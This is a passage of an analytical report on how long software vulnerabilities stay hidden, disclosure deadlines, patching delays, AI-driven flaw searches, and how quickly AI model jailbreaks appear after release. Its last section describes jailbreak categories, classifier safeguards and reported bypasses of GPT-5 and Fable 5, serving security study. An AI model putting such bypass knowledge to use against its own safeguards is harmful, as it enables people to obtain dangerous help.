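| tcpdump | network traffic capture | 8.7 | 8.9 |

Linux, Firefox and Chromium account for about three-quarters of the matched vulnerabilities, so the four-year figure mostly reflects those three projects. If each project counts equally, the mean is 5.3 years.

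Taking all the projects together, the share of flaws still unfixed after t days is close to

e^(−t/1501)

This exponential curve fits well up to about 5,000 days, which covers 98% of the data. If every flaw followed it, a hidden flaw would have about a 22% chance of being fixed in the coming year, whether it was a month old or ten years old. A tenth of the flaws lasted longer than 3,520 days, or nearly ten years.

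The type of flaw seems to have little effect on how long it stays hidden. Alexopoulos and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between types within Linux, Firefox or Chromium. Some types lasted longer than others across the whole collection, but this was because different projects have different mixtures of types. They suggest that people find a project's flaws in more or less random order.

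### The flaws that nobody has found

These lifetimes cover only flaws that somebody eventually found. Researchers estimate a flaw's lifetime by working back from its fix, so the data leaves out flaws that were still hidden when it was collected, including the ones that are hardest to find. The problem is worse for young projects, because a flaw that takes 30 years to find cannot appear in the records of a 15-year-old project.

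The effect can be large. In a hypothetical project, developers add flaws at a steady rate for 15 years, and each flaw takes an average of 20 years to find, following the same exponential pattern. By the end of the 15 years, people have found only 30% of the flaws. Those flaws lasted an average of 4.4 years, so an estimate based only on them would be less than a quarter of the true average.

The cut-off may well have shortened the lifetimes measured in the study, judging by the ratio of the median to the mean. In a pure exponential distribution, this ratio is 69%. In the invented project, the cut-off removes the longest lifetimes and raises the ratio to 84%. In the study, the ratio is 72% for all the vulnerabilities together, but at least 77% within each of the 11 projects and above 80% in most of them. The cut-off can't fully explain the ratios in every project, and averaging the dates could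 also have distorted them.

The cut-off would also help explain why lifetimes appear to be growing. The average age of the flaws fixed each year rose by about 43 days a year across the collection, and faster in Linux. In the invented project, it would rise by about 145 days a year between the tenth and fifteenth years, even if neither the code's quality nor anyone's skill at finding flaws changed. Alexopoulos and colleagues rejected a more optimistic explanation, that developers are adding fewer new flaws and working through a backlog of old ones, because the distribution of lifetimes kept its exponential shape as the average rose.

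Fixed flaws are younger on average than the code around them, and in Chromium the gap is widening. The researchers take this as a hopeful sign that the oldest code is maturing and has few flaws left. The same gap would appear if people seldom searched the old code, but the researchers doubt that people treat old and very old code so differently when looking for flaws.

### Flaws that somebody was keeping secret

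A better way to learn about hidden flaws is to study someone's collection of them. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American research institute, examined more than 200 *zero-days*, vulnerabilities that someone knows about before the software's maker has a fix. A private group had found them and written working attacks for them. The flaws stayed out of public view for an average of 6.9 years after the group found them. A quarter became public within a year and a half, and another quarter stayed hidden for more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found only about 6% of the stockpile.

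RAND's seven-year figure and the four-year figure for open-source projects measure different things. RAND started counting when the private group found the flaw, so its figure excludes any time the flaw existed before that. If flaws followed the four-year exponential curve, one that a private group had just found would be expected to last another four years. RAND's longer figure may reflect different software or the group's choice of which flaws to keep. RAND also accounted for flaws that were still secret when its study ended, which the open-source study could not do.

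*The Secret Life of CVEs* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2023) gives a very different figure, a median lifetime of 34 days. A CVE is a vulnerability's entry in the standard public catalogue. The paper's "lifetime" is a repair delay, counted from the first public mention of a flaw to a project's last recorded change dealing with it, and the figure excludes cases that took more than a year.

| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Typical length |
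|---|---|---|---|
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | someone writes the flawed code | developers fix it | mean 4.1 years, median 3.0 |
| Ablon and Bogart | a private group finds the flaw | the flaw becomes public | mean 6.9 years |
| Przymus and colleagues | first public mention | last recorded fix in a project | median 34 days |

The samples differ too much to compare exactly, but a flaw in this kind of software typically goes unnoticed for years, and developers take weeks to fix it once it is public.

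### Whether many eyes make bugs shallow

The programmer Eric Raymond wrote in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He called this Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who created Linux. If it held for security flaws, developers should find and fix them quickly in widely used open-source software.

OpenSSL is hard to reconcile with this view. It ran on a large share of the world's web servers and anyone could read its code, yet its flaws lasted seven years on average. Heartbleed was found sooner than that, but Log4Shell took about eight years. Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free library that a vast number of business programs use to record their activity. It let an attacker take over a machine by getting the program to record a short piece of text. The flaw was introduced with a new feature in 2013, and a member of Alibaba's cloud security team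 reported it to the library's developers in November 2021. The feature worked as its designers had intended, so honest users had no malfunction to report.

Raymond could fairly reply that he meant people who test and work on the code, and that OpenSSL had very few of them. It had one full-time developer when Heartbleed was discovered. Google employs people to look for flaws in Chromium and pays outsiders who report them, and Chromium's flaws have the shortest lifetimes in the table. But Chromium is also fairly young, and flaws' lifetimes closely follow the age of the code, so the table cannot separate the two explanations. With this reply, Raymond would also be conceding that wide use alone does not protect anyone, since a library can have a billion users while hardly anyone reads its code.

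Having many developers may not speed up repairs much once a flaw is public. Przymus and colleagues found a median repair time of 68 days in projects with more than 1,000 contributors, compared with 24 to 28 days in smaller ones. The association is weak, and big projects have more complicated code.

New releases often have a quiet period, too. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei, Blaze and Smith (2010) looked at the gaps between the first few vulnerabilities reported in popular programs. For most releases, it took longer to find the first vulnerability than to find the second after the first. Ordinary faults tend to show the opposite pattern, since the most frequent ones appear right away. Clark and colleagues called the quiet period a honeymoon and explained it by unfamiliarity, since people need time to learn a system before they can break it. If a release has spread to millions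 of machines without a reported vulnerability in its first months, the reason may be that nobody has studied it yet.

Researchers disagree about whether a program eventually runs out of flaws. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (Rescorla, 2005) found no clear decline in the rate at which people discovered vulnerabilities in several operating systems. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) did find a decline in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers emphasize auditing their code. Of the vulnerabilities reported in OpenBSD over seven and a half years, 62% had been in the code since the first version studied, from 1998. Half of these old flaws took more than two and a half years to find, but reports of them became less frequent over time.

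Such a decline is hard to interpret because, as Alexopoulos and colleagues note, reports can also fall when people search less. In June 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported that an OpenAI security project had found a 23-year-old memory error in OpenBSD's kernel. One flaw doesn't overturn a trend, but this one was already in the code, undiscovered, when Ozment and Schechter did their count, so they couldn't have included it.

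### Automatic search before AI

A *fuzzer* is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and checks for crashes. This tests the program on malformed data, which honest users almost never send.

Random testing can take a very long time to find a flaw that only rare inputs trigger. If a flaw appears only when one 32-bit number in the input has a particular value, a fuzzer trying 1,000 random inputs a second would need about 50 days on average to find it. If a second 32-bit number must also be right, the average rises to almost 600 million years. Modern fuzzers shorten the search by tracking which inputs make the program run code it has not run before, and building on those. If the program checks the two numbers one after the other, the fuzzer can keep the first correct value while it searches for the second, which cuts the average to about 100 days.

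These fuzzers came into wide use on open-source software around 2016. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected them to first raise the average lifetime of fixed flaws by finding old ones, then lower it by catching new ones early. They tested this on Linux by comparing memory errors, which fuzzers are best at finding, with other kinds of flaw between 2011 and 2020. Average lifetimes changed in much the same way for both groups, with no sign of the expected rise and fall.

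The public catalogue leaves out many of the bugs that fuzzers find, which weakens this evidence against them. The fuzzer syzkaller, for example, has found more than 3,000 Linux bugs that developers then fixed. Most never received a catalogue entry, in some cases because developers fixed them before the next release. Flaws that fuzzers catch within weeks therefore tend to be missing from the data, which keeps the recorded lifetimes long.

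Fuzzing also never seems to find every flaw. A researcher using syzkaller found a batch of flaws in Linux's USB code in 2017 and another in 2019. Another team then built a fuzzer that imitates USB devices and found still more, as each new method reached flaws that the previous ones could not.

### Searching with AI

A language model can read code and reason about what it does, as a human expert would, and then write a test to check whether a suspected flaw is real. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* describes how the researcher Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 model to find one flaw in the Linux kernel. The Hacker News reported that by June 2026, OpenAI's security project had produced 24 working attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of a Linux machine.

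In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a much bigger search. In one run costing $1.2 million, a system of AI agents confirmed 948 different vulnerabilities of this kind in the kernel and wrote a patch for each. The agents used an unreleased model specialised in security, and the run cost about $1,280 per flaw, according to Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*. Hacking contests pay between $20,000 and $70,000 for one such attack, according to OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026).

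The Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI обнаружили 948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux* (2026) says that OpenAI's agents examined 5,034 sections of Linux kernel code and suspected 2,308 flaws. They reproduced 1,724 of these, or about three quarters, on test machines and turned 948 into attacks that took full control of the system. They also wrote working attacks for 291 flaws that leak information. OpenAI acknowledges that AI models produce many false alarms, which add to the backlog of the volunteers and engineers who maintain open-source code. According to OpenNET, people checked each attack and patch at the end in this case.

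Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used the company's AI programming agent to find several Linux kernel flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network. One had been there for 23 years, according to *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*. It predates the kernel's current change history, which begins in 2005. Alexopoulos and colleagues excluded such flaws from the Linux cases they traced by hand, because that history would have understated their age.

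Finds like this attract attention because they are extreme. Extending the exponential curve well past the point where it fits gives about one flaw in 270 surviving for 23 years, so a few that old are unsurprising among thousands. But these finds show that some very old code still contains serious flaws, which counts against the more hopeful reading of the Chromium data.

### How many are left

The 948 flaws came from 2.8 million lines of code, about 7% of the kernel. The agents had picked out those lines as the most promising places to look, so it would be a mistake to scale the count up to the whole kernel, which would give more than 13,000. For the lines searched, 948 is a minimum, because it covers only one kind of flaw and only what one system could confirm in one run.

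An earlier search suggests that the total could be far higher than the minimum. Fikar's *OpenAI našlo 948 lokálních eskalací práv v linuxovém jádře* reports that the new model found about five times as many of these flaws as a model OpenAI had used in July, even though developers had been patching the kernel in between. July's list was therefore far from complete. The number of flaws found depends on the searcher as well as the code, so a better model next year may well find more in the same code.

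Biologists have a way to estimate a population they can't count, and it works for flaws too. Suppose two teams search the same code independently and each finds 900 flaws. If 450 are on both lists, the second team found half of what the first team found, so it probably found about half of everything, and the total is around 1,800. If only 90 are on both lists, the total is around 9,000. In general,

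estimated total = (first team's finds × second team's finds) / finds in common

The estimate works only if the teams search independently. Two searches with similar AI models would tend to find and miss the same flaws, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Outsiders found only about 6% of the flaws in RAND's stockpile in a year, which suggests little overlap among human searchers.

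The number of hidden flaws also depends on how fast developers add them. If they add 100 a year and each one lasts four years, the code will contain about 400 at any time. If each one really lasts 20 years, the number will eventually settle at about 2,000. One big search reduces the number, but it rises again as developers add new code. Checking every change as developers make it would shorten the time flaws last, at least for flaws that the tool can recognise.

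From version 6.9 to 6.19, each Linux kernel release fixed about 500 catalogued vulnerabilities. The number has since risen to nearly 2,000 per release as AI systems have submitted large numbers of reports, according to TechSpot (2026). These totals include many minor bugs, because since 2024 the kernel's developers have given a catalogue entry to almost any fix that might affect security.

Rescorla doubted that searching for flaws was worthwhile. If a program's supply of flaws barely shrinks, fixing one does little to stop an attacker from finding another, while announcing it tells attackers where to look on machines that have not installed the fix. Removing 948 at once could noticeably reduce the supply, at least among the flaws that current models can find. But an attacker with a comparable model could run the same search at about $1,280 a flaw, and would need only one flaw that the defenders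 had not yet fixed.

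## From discovery to repair: disclosure deadlines, attacks and patches

A researcher who finds a flaw in somebody else's program usually has to rely on its maker to fix it for users, so the researcher must decide whom to tell and when. Most researchers now practise *coordinated disclosure*, which means telling the maker privately and publishing the details later. The main disagreement is over how long to wait before publishing.

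### From private report to publication

The finder first sends the maker a private report that explains the flaw and how to trigger it. The maker triages the report by reproducing the problem and judging how serious it is, then writes, tests and releases a fix. Finally, the finder publishes the technical details so others can check the fix and look for similar flaws.

Software makers usually have 90 days to fix a reported flaw before it is made public. The best-known version of this deadline comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. The team explains the rules it has followed since 2021 in an FAQ that it keeps up to date (Project Zero, 2019). If the maker releases a fix within 90 days, the team waits another 30 days for users to install it before publishing the flaw. Otherwise it publishes on day 90, unless the maker promises a fix within the next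 14 days. The deadline is seven days for flaws that attackers are already using. Google extended the deadline in only 10 of about 2,100 cases, including Spectre and Meltdown, which were flaws in computer processors.

Of the 1,927 flaws Project Zero reported since the 14-day extension became available in 2015, software makers fixed 1,629 within the 90-day deadline and another 238 during the extension. Project Zero published the other 60, about 3%, without a fix.

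In November 2026, Google's Project Zero announced that its 90-day disclosure deadline had become too long. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) explains that language models help attackers find flaws and can also identify the flaw that a patch repairs. It calls the assumption that attacks begin as soon as a patch is released "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". The team also now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it no longer has time to negotiate over each one. *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the deadline will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. *What Project Zero's new disclosure clock means for you* (Owen, 2026) adds that the team has dropped the extra 30 days for installing the fix.

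Anthropic followed three days later with *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). For flaws it reports from January 2027, the disclosure deadline will be 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. According to Zorz's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026), one reason is that AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. But under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company will still generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. If Silvanovich is right about how fast attackers can read a patch, that wait mostly keeps defenders uninformed, though it may still slow down less capable attackers.

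### Whether deadlines protect users

Before Project Zero existed, its researchers spent more than a decade letting software makers set the timetable for fixes. Many fixes took over six months and some never came. After disclosure deadlines were introduced, one maker responded 40% faster and another doubled how often it released security updates. These examples come from Project Zero itself, which does not name the companies, but makers seem to have little reason to hurry without some pressure. Waiting for a fix is safe only if nobody else knows about the flaw, and the researcher can't check that.

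The objection to disclosure deadlines is that publishing an unfixed flaw tells attackers about it before users have a patch to install. Google and Microsoft fell out over this in 2015 after Google disclosed a flaw under its rigid deadline, according to Tech Brew. Project Zero replies that publishing a few unfixed flaws hardly helps attackers. It argues that an attack usually has to combine several flaws, that a typical report describes only one, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could probably have found a substitute for that flaw.

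The original case for deadlines was strong, as an invented but realistic example shows. Suppose a deadline cuts the average repair time for 1,000 flaws from 180 days to 60. That removes 120,000 days of hidden risk, counting each flaw's days separately. If 30 of the flaws miss the deadline and stay public for 14 days without a fix, that adds 420 days of public risk. The deadline would do more harm than good only if a day of public risk were almost 300 times as dangerous as a day of hidden risk.

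Now suppose a tighter deadline cuts the average from 60 days to 30, but 300 flaws miss it and each stays public for another 30 days. The deadline removes 30,000 hidden days and adds 9,000 public ones, so it does net harm if a public day is more than about three times as dangerous as a hidden one. The case for a 30-day limit therefore depends heavily on makers speeding up enough to meet it. Project Zero's old reply is also weaker now that writing an attack is cheaper, as OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel showed.

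Makers are not yet close to a 30-day standard. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* tracks the team's reports since mid-2025. By 3 November 2026, makers had dealt with 57 of that year's reports, in a median of 42 days. Of these, 38 took more than 30 days and 21 took more than 60. Six more were past the 90-day limit with no fix, and five of those concerned Google's own Android software or Pixel phones. The median is probably too low, because more than 40 recent reports were still open and the slow ones among them are not yet counted. But makers were working to a 90-day deadline, and some could probably have gone faster. The volunteers behind FreeType, a library for drawing text, fixed one flaw on the day they heard about it.

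### How soon attackers use a flaw

Google uses break-ins investigated by Mandiant, its incident-response business, to estimate the average *time to exploit*, the time between the release of a patch and the first known attack. The estimate fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. For 2025, it is −7 days, which means that the first known attack came an average of a week before the patch.

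The average time from patch to attack can be negative even when most attacks begin after the patch. If attackers first exploit nine flaws five days after the patch and one flaw 115 days before it, the average is −7 days. A few *zero-days* that attackers used secretly for months could account for much of the fall in the average.

The average also covers only flaws known to have been attacked. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks such flaws, counted 495 first reported as exploited in the first half of 2026, equal to about 1.4% of the vulnerabilities published in those months (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). So an administrator with a hundred patches to install can't conclude that attackers are already using all hundred flaws.

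A patch can still be useful after attacks have begun. In 2025, at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server before a fix existed, and three more began exploiting it afterwards. Customers who installed the fix quickly were protected against those three.

VulnCheck's *2025 Q1 Trends in Vulnerability Exploitation* (Garrity, 2025) examined 159 flaws first publicly reported as exploited in the first three months of 2025. For 45 of them (28.3%), evidence of an attack was public within a day of the flaw's entry in the CVE catalogue. The figure is often misreported as the share of all vulnerabilities that attackers exploit within 24 hours of disclosure, which would be far smaller. AlgeriaTech, among others, also misattributes it to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* report.

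VulnCheck's newer figures show no steady rise. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, for all of 2025, attackers exploited 28.96% of the flaws on or before the day of publication, up from 23.6% in 2024. The share fell to 23.43% in the first half of 2026, but that figure may be revised upward because evidence of early attacks can surface long afterwards. The 2024 figure had already risen for this reason, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2025* (2025).

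Other measures of speed differ by months because they cover different flaws and start or end at different events. The security company Rapid7 (2026) measured the time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities.

| Source | Period measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help Net Security, on Mandiant's report | patch to first attack | mean −1 day (2024) | mean −7 days (2025) |
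| Rapid7 | publication to CISA's list | median 8.5 days (2024) | median 5 days (2025) |
| Garrity | publication to evidence of attack | median 120 days (2025) | median 80 days (first half of 2026) |

All three intervals are shrinking, but the number of quick attacks has barely changed. About 200 vulnerabilities were attacked within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, similar to Garrity's figures for 2024 and 2025. The number of published vulnerabilities had risen 45% in six months, so up to mid-2026, at least, attackers were not keeping pace with publication.

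### Legal deadlines once attacks begin

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets reporting deadlines for makers whose products are under attack. The reporting duties were due to start on 11 September 2026, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy. A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send a fuller notice within 72 hours, and submit a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Makers file these reports through one platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

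None of these is a deadline for producing the fix. The duty begins only when the maker learns of an attack, so it would not have shortened the two years before anyone reported Heartbleed. Its main benefit may be to warn the authorities earlier, who could then alert others at risk. It also creates a dated record of when the maker learned of an attack, which the public records lack.

A 2026 directive from the US cybersecurity agency CISA calls for installing patches within as little as three days when a flaw is especially dangerous, for instance because attackers are already using it.

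### After the fix is published

*The Attack of the Clones*, the study of Windows computers, found that a fix took about 45 days on average to reach half of the vulnerable machines, excluding fixes that never reached half. When an attack became available, typically no more than 14% of the vulnerable machines had the fix. Even among security analysts, a fix took 18 days to reach half of the machines.

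If half of the machines still vulnerable installed the fix every 45 days, the average machine would stay vulnerable for 65 days, and 95% would have the fix after about 194 days. In practice, the last machines take much longer. Only about a quarter of the fixes ever reached 95% of machines during the five years of data.

The study covers vulnerabilities from 2008 to 2012, when several of the programs were only starting to update themselves. Automatic updates sped up patching even then, and they are more common now. But they can miss copies that nobody opens. Earlier research on Chrome counted only browsers in active use and found that 97% had a new version within 21 days. *The Attack of the Clones* counted every computer with Chrome installed and found that reaching 95% took 447 days. An unused copy can still be dangerous. The researchers built a browser add-on that replaced an up-to-date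 part of Adobe Reader with an old, vulnerable version left on the same machine.

Shared code causes another delay. For 80 flaws in code shared by two programs, the study found that the two fixes came out a median of 11 days apart and at most 118 days apart. Attackers can study the first fix and use what they learn against the other program. Willis (2025), of Project Zero, calls the wait for a product's maker to adopt a supplier's fix the "upstream patch gap". Since July 2025, his team has announced its reports within about a week of making them, naming the product but not describing the flaw, so that companies using the component can prepare. Project Zero lists the date a fix first reached a user's device for only 11 of the 57 reports closed in 2026.

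The gap is widest for devices that nobody updates. wolfSSL, an encryption library, runs on billions of devices. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that would let an attacker convincingly fake a bank's website. wolfSSL's developers fixed the flaw, but each device stays vulnerable until its maker releases an update and somebody installs it. If the maker no longer supports the device, that update may never come. The same problem affects old routers and firewalls, and CISA issued a separate directive about them in the first half of 2026.

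Installing a fix doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that spies plant on network devices. It routinely survives ordinary clean-up and has gone unnoticed for nearly 400 days.

### Project Glasswing as a queue

In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a group of organisations early access to Mythos Preview so that they could look for flaws in their own software. It had kept Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The programme provides an unusually detailed public record of what happens after AI makes flaws easy to find.

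Every finding starts as a candidate, a suspected flaw that no person has checked. Outside security firms try to reproduce it and, if it is real, write a report for the project's maintainers, who are often volunteers. Some maintainers ask for unchecked findings, and Anthropic sends them those directly. The table compares the counts Anthropic (2026) published in May with those on its dashboard in November.

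| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, unchecked | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by the project | 97 | 629 |

Over those 164 days, the models added about 91 candidates a day. Each day, outside firms reviewed 27, maintainers received 21 reports, and just over three patches came out. These rates are rough, partly because the May counts cover only Mythos Preview, while the November counts cover all of Anthropic's models. But the backlog is growing at every stage. The number of reported findings without a patch rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Clearing them at the recent rate of patching would take nearly four years, even if no more reports arrived.

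Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw. This average probably covers only the flaws that maintainers had already patched, in which case there could still be a long queue of unpatched ones. The programme was a few weeks old, so a flaw that would take six months to patch could not yet have been counted.

In September, Garrity compared these claims with Anthropic's public ledger, which has an entry for each finding the company has reported or plans to report. Each entry starts as a hash, a digital fingerprint that lets outsiders check later that Anthropic hasn't changed the details. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), he counted 2,736 entries out of 26,153 candidates, with 202 of the entries marked as fixed. The fixed entries made up 0.8% of the candidates, but most candidates had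 never reached a maintainer. About 9% of the 2,298 entries marked as reported or fixed were fixed.

Even 9% understates how much maintainers had repaired. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patches when Garrity found 202 on the ledger, which the company had updated only in occasional batches. Many reports were also still recent. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and then Anthropic has to search the code for the change. The open-source counts also exclude flaws that Glasswing's partners repaired in their own products, such as the 271 that Mozilla fixed in one version of Firefox.

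Other problems with the data make the programme look more productive than it was. Unchecked reports can be wrong, and *About this dashboard* (2026), which Anthropic updated in November, shows that the company lowered some totals because many reported findings were duplicates. Claude also tended to overrate severity. Among findings rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. The ledger now addresses part of that complaint, though outsiders can't examine a finding until Anthropic discloses it.

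Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches. They were already dealing with many poor AI-written bug reports from other people. Companies repairing their own code have moved much faster. One of Anthropic's publicly available models helped its business customers patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These companies have paid staff and don't have to wait for a volunteer to get to an outsider's report.

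Anthropic's policy is now to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it a large batch of reports, except for flaws that attackers are already using. This keeps maintainers from being overwhelmed, but the countdown to disclosure starts only when they receive a report. A flaw can therefore wait in Anthropic's queue for months with no deadline, during which other people may find it. By September, the ledger listed 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them.

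## How soon jailbreaks are found after an AI model is released

Security flaws can go undiscovered in popular software for years, but people often claim to have found a way around an AI model's safeguards on the day it comes out. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model into helping with something its developer meant it to refuse. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and at least three groups of researchers claimed to have jailbroken it within a day, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI's new safety-training method*. Testers inside and outside the company had spent about 5,000 hours *red-teaming* the model, which means attacking it to find its weaknesses.

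Other measurements make jailbreaking look much harder. British government experts needed more than seven hours to break one model's safeguards, and an American non-profit estimated in July 2026 that breaking either of the two best-defended models it tested would probably cost over $14,000. These results are compatible because they measure different things: the calendar time from launch to the first public bypass, the expert hours needed to find one, and the cost to an attacker. If a jailbreak takes 1,000 hours of work to find on average, and 10,000 people each try for an hour on launch evening, somebody will almost certainly find it that night, although one person working full-time would need about six months.

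### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks also differ in what they get a model to do. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the differences by describing how the company blocks requests. A *classifier*, a smaller AI system that runs alongside the main model, checks each conversation and stops the model from answering requests that look dangerous. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic also has them block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request in this margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets help with one specific dangerous task, and a universal jailbreak gets help with a whole class of dangerous tasks.

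Universal jailbreaks worry developers most because serious harm usually takes many steps. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe for consistently getting accurate, harmful information, rather than getting a model to produce something toxic once. Davies works on jailbreaks at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body whose experts did the seven-hour test.

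Testers define universal jailbreaks differently. FAR.AI, an American non-profit, calls an attack universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as cyberattacks. AISI uses the term more loosely for attacks that work across a range of malicious requests to a given model. A developer who reports that nobody has found a universal jailbreak may therefore know of many narrower ones.

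### The first claims after a launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It shares its underlying model with Mythos 5 but has much stronger safeguards so that the public can use it. The first jailbreak claims came as quickly as they had for GPT-5. 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks and offers a tool for testing models, tried its catalogue of known jailbreaks on Fable 5 at launch, and 11 worked, according to Hall (2026) in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*. A hacker who goes by Pliny the Liberator announced a bypass shortly after the release, but Anthropic rejected the claim in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Researchers at Amazon also reported a bypass.

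| Model and launch | Who made the claim | When | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | NeuralTrust, a security company | Within a day | Instructions for a petrol bomb |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | Tenable, a security company | Within a day | A petrol bomb recipe |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | SPLX, a security company | Within a day | Low safety scores on more than 1,000 test attacks |
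| Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 0DIN, a jailbreak bounty company | Same day | 11 known jailbreaks worked, but it did not describe the answers |
| Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | Pliny the Liberator, a hacker | By 12 June | Material on hacking, chemistry and explosives, which Anthropic calls general and already public |
| Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | Amazon researchers | By 12 June | Flaws in test code, and one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw |

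Most of these claims come from companies that sell security services, and most of the answers they describe are less alarming than the headlines. For example, people could find recipes for petrol bombs long before chatbots existed. SPLX's result also depended heavily on the test setup. GPT-5 scored 2.4% for security with no standing safety instructions and 43.4% with a basic set, which is closer to how a careful business would use it.

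Anthropic said that some of the text Pliny published did not come from Fable 5, and that persuading the model not to refuse does not switch off the classifiers, which run separately. CyberScoop reported that outside research had not found a way past Fable 5's safeguards on hacking. This seems inconsistent with 0DIN's count of 11 jailbreaks unless those jailbreaks concerned other subjects or produced only harmless answers, and Hall doesn't give enough detail to tell.

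As with software flaws, someone may also have succeeded before the first public claim and kept quiet. People rarely announce failed attempts to jailbreak a model, so the table can't show how long the first bypass typically takes.

### Why the first bypass comes so quickly

When a new model is released, researchers can retry years of published jailbreak methods, and a company with a catalogue of them can run them all automatically. 0DIN's catalogue produced 130 working jailbreaks against Claude Opus 4.7, 91 against its successor Opus 4.8, and 11 against Fable 5. Anthropic's safeguards have evidently improved, but the Fable 5 count is a minimum because Anthropic withdrew the model before 0DIN had finished testing.

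Jailbreaks are also easy to attempt, since anyone with an ordinary account can try one and the reply usually shows at once whether it worked. Hall mentions tens of thousands of researchers in 0DIN's community alone. If 20,000 people each spent 15 minutes on a new model, they would put in 5,000 hours, as much as all the red-teaming of GPT-5.

The red-teamers may also have been looking for a different kind of jailbreak. Davies describes one model that took his team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Companies put their strongest defences around a few subjects, so a developer can truthfully report strong protection while people on social media are already posting offensive or dangerous replies on other topics. Most of the early claims in the table probably involve these less defended topics.

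### Hours of expert work

AISI's measurements avoid some of these problems because its own experts attack each model and aim for a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers systems released up to October 2025, compares two models released six months apart. Jailbreaking the first model for biological misuse took 10 minutes of expert time, and the second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. The answers AISI extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

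The 10 minutes and the seven hours measure somewhat different work. For the first model, the expert found and applied an attack that was already public, while the team testing the second had to invent one. If somebody published the second attack, the next person might need only minutes to use it, until the developer blocked it. Each new method has to be invented only once, so the hours this takes experts protect the public only as long as the method stays private or the developer can block it quickly.

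AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by then, but the effort required varied widely, and not only between biology and other subjects. Davies reports that his team took from about 30 minutes to about five hours to jailbreak recent models from different companies for the same kind of request. The effort also depended on the type of access, with open-weight models taking about as little time as the worst-defended hosted ones.

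Smarter models have not proved much harder to jailbreak. In a public competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan AI, a model's score on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the improvement in resistance to the money and staff that companies devote to defences. Davies also expects attackers to keep getting better, as his own team has. If attackers are improving, a model that takes seven hours to jailbreak today has stronger defences than one that took seven hours two years ago, so times from different years are hard to compare.

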